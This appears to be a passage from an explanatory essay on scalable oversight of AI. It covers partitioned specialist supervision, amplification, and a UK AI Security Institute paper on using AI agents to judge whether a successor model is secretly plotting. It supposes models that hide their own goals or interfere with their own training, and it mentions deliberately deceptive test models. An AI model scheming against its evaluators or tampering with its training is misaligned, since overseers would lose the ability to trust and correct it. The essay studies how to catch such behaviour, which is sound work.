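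Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt when he asked how agents who understand arithmetic could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano called this an empirical disagreement and hoped experiments would resolve it. Shah thinks HCH is so large that people shouldn't put much trust in their intuitions about whether it could match Ramanujan. That seems right, but it is also a reason to be wary of hopeful intuitions.

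Overseers only need to recognize a good idea, which is often easier than having it. If an AI system produced Ramanujan's formula, H could try it on a few streets and then ask for a proof that can be checked in Lean. H would have no comparable test for an inspired transit plan.

### Specialists who can only rule out answers

People may still be able to supervise a system more capable than they are if each of them can reliably reject some of its mistakes. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) develops this idea for multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but can be confident that it isn't a heart disease.

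In their method, one specialist is responsible for each of the K possible answers. For each question, the researchers choose a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI system had avoided the rejected option. Suppose it avoids the rejected option on a share q of these questions. Its accuracy on all the questions is then, on average:

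accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist happened to reject. If the system picks the rejected option 10% of the time, it is wrong about 30% of the time, so its accuracy can be estimated at 70% without anyone knowing the correct answers.

This information is weaker than an ordinary answer key, so matching the key's precision takes more questions. Yin and colleagues show that it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of answer options and A is the system's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about four times as many questions for four options and 27 times as many for 20. They used the method to measure models' accuracy on finance and medical benchmarks without an answer key. They also used the estimates to improve a system of AI agents.

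The specialists must be very reliable, though. Suppose that 2% of their rejections are wrong and that the AI system always gives the right answer. Its estimated accuracy under the formula is then 94% with four options and only 62% with 20, because the formula multiplies the specialists' error rate by K − 1. The result is also an average over many questions. To confirm a particular answer by elimination, people would need a rejection from the specialist for every other option.

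Organizations use a looser form of this arrangement when they let each discipline object within its own field. This works if every serious mistake falls in somebody's field. No specialist at Boeing or the FAA could have ruled out the original MCAS from the sensor, the software or the pilot alone, because the danger came from the three together. Yin and colleagues also start with a complete list of possible answers, while a regulator has to find out what might be wrong.

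### Ten papers with one assumption

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, examined a harder kind of oversight in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable model is safe. This research produces a single estimate of the probability that the new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If that probability is high enough, the new model helps assess its successor, much as each version of X in amplification helps train the next.

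Some of this research, such as a proof or a piece of code, is easy to check, but much of it requires judgement. Researchers can't safely release a new model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they study substitutes, such as its answers to questions about honesty or the behaviour of a smaller model they have deliberately made deceptive. Somebody then has to decide how much those results show about the new model. The institute's researchers worry most about questions on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because asking more people won't correct an error they all share.

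Splitting the assessment into subtasks still leaves some of these judgements within the subtasks. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deceptive small model is, and experts could disagree about that just as the FDA's reviewers disagreed about Study 301. Existing proposals, including amplification, assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly.

The institute's researchers still think that splitting is useful if people can judge each subtask more accurately than the whole. They leave open how often that is true in alignment research. The parts may need to be much easier than the whole. Suppose experts get a whole question right 60% of the time, and can split it into three parts that they must all get right. If they judge each part correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, they get all three right only 51% of the time. To match their original 60%,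 they would need to get each part right about 84% of the time.

The other difficulty is recombination. The institute gives the example of ten papers that find no plotting but share one theory of how models behave. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is correct, the overall conclusion can be far too confident.

Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. Suppose that before reading the papers, people think there is a 10% chance that the model is plotting. If the theory is right, each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result for an honest model and a 30% chance for a plotting one. If the theory is wrong, the studies can't detect plotting, and the chance is 90% for both. There is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong.

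| How people treat ten reassuring papers | How strongly they favour honesty | Remaining chance of plotting |
|---|---|---|
| As independent evidence | about 59,000 to 1 | about 1 in 530,000 |
| As sharing a theory that may be wrong | about 20 to 1 | about 1 in 180 |

An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change the second row. The evidence can't favour honesty by more than 20 to 1 until somebody tests the theory itself.

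Here the person recombining the evidence knows that the papers share a theory and how likely that theory is to be wrong. In practice, people may not notice what the papers have in common. AI agents with the same training share blind spots, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Comparing the papers two at a time can also miss a connection. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the results match, no two of the three facts are related, but any two determine the third.

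Relationships between findings can also change suddenly. A new model might learn to interfere with its own training, which would undermine every paper that had assumed it couldn't. The institute's researchers say no existing protocol handles this well. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, not into uncertain findings that may all be wrong together.

They suggest some partial remedies. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have proposed mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other with diagrams called Bayesian belief networks. An agent could also pick a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. Or it could run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone,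 and its accuracy would show how much of the original findings those studies had captured.

The researchers think AI-written work will be harder to check than human work in other ways too. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming test", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

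Human organizations may also make divided oversight look safer than it would be for advanced AI, because they can usually learn from their mistakes. The FAA, for example, can order repairs to aircraft already in service. An organization that wrongly clears a dangerous AI model might not get another chance.

To measure the problem, the institute's researchers propose tests on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. The non-experts would use AI help to combine findings whose errors are related, and experts would supply the correct answers. This is close to Cotra's sandwiching, which Wentworth thought would have predictable results. Alternatively, the researchers suggest using finished research projects whose results are too recent for the models to have learned in training.
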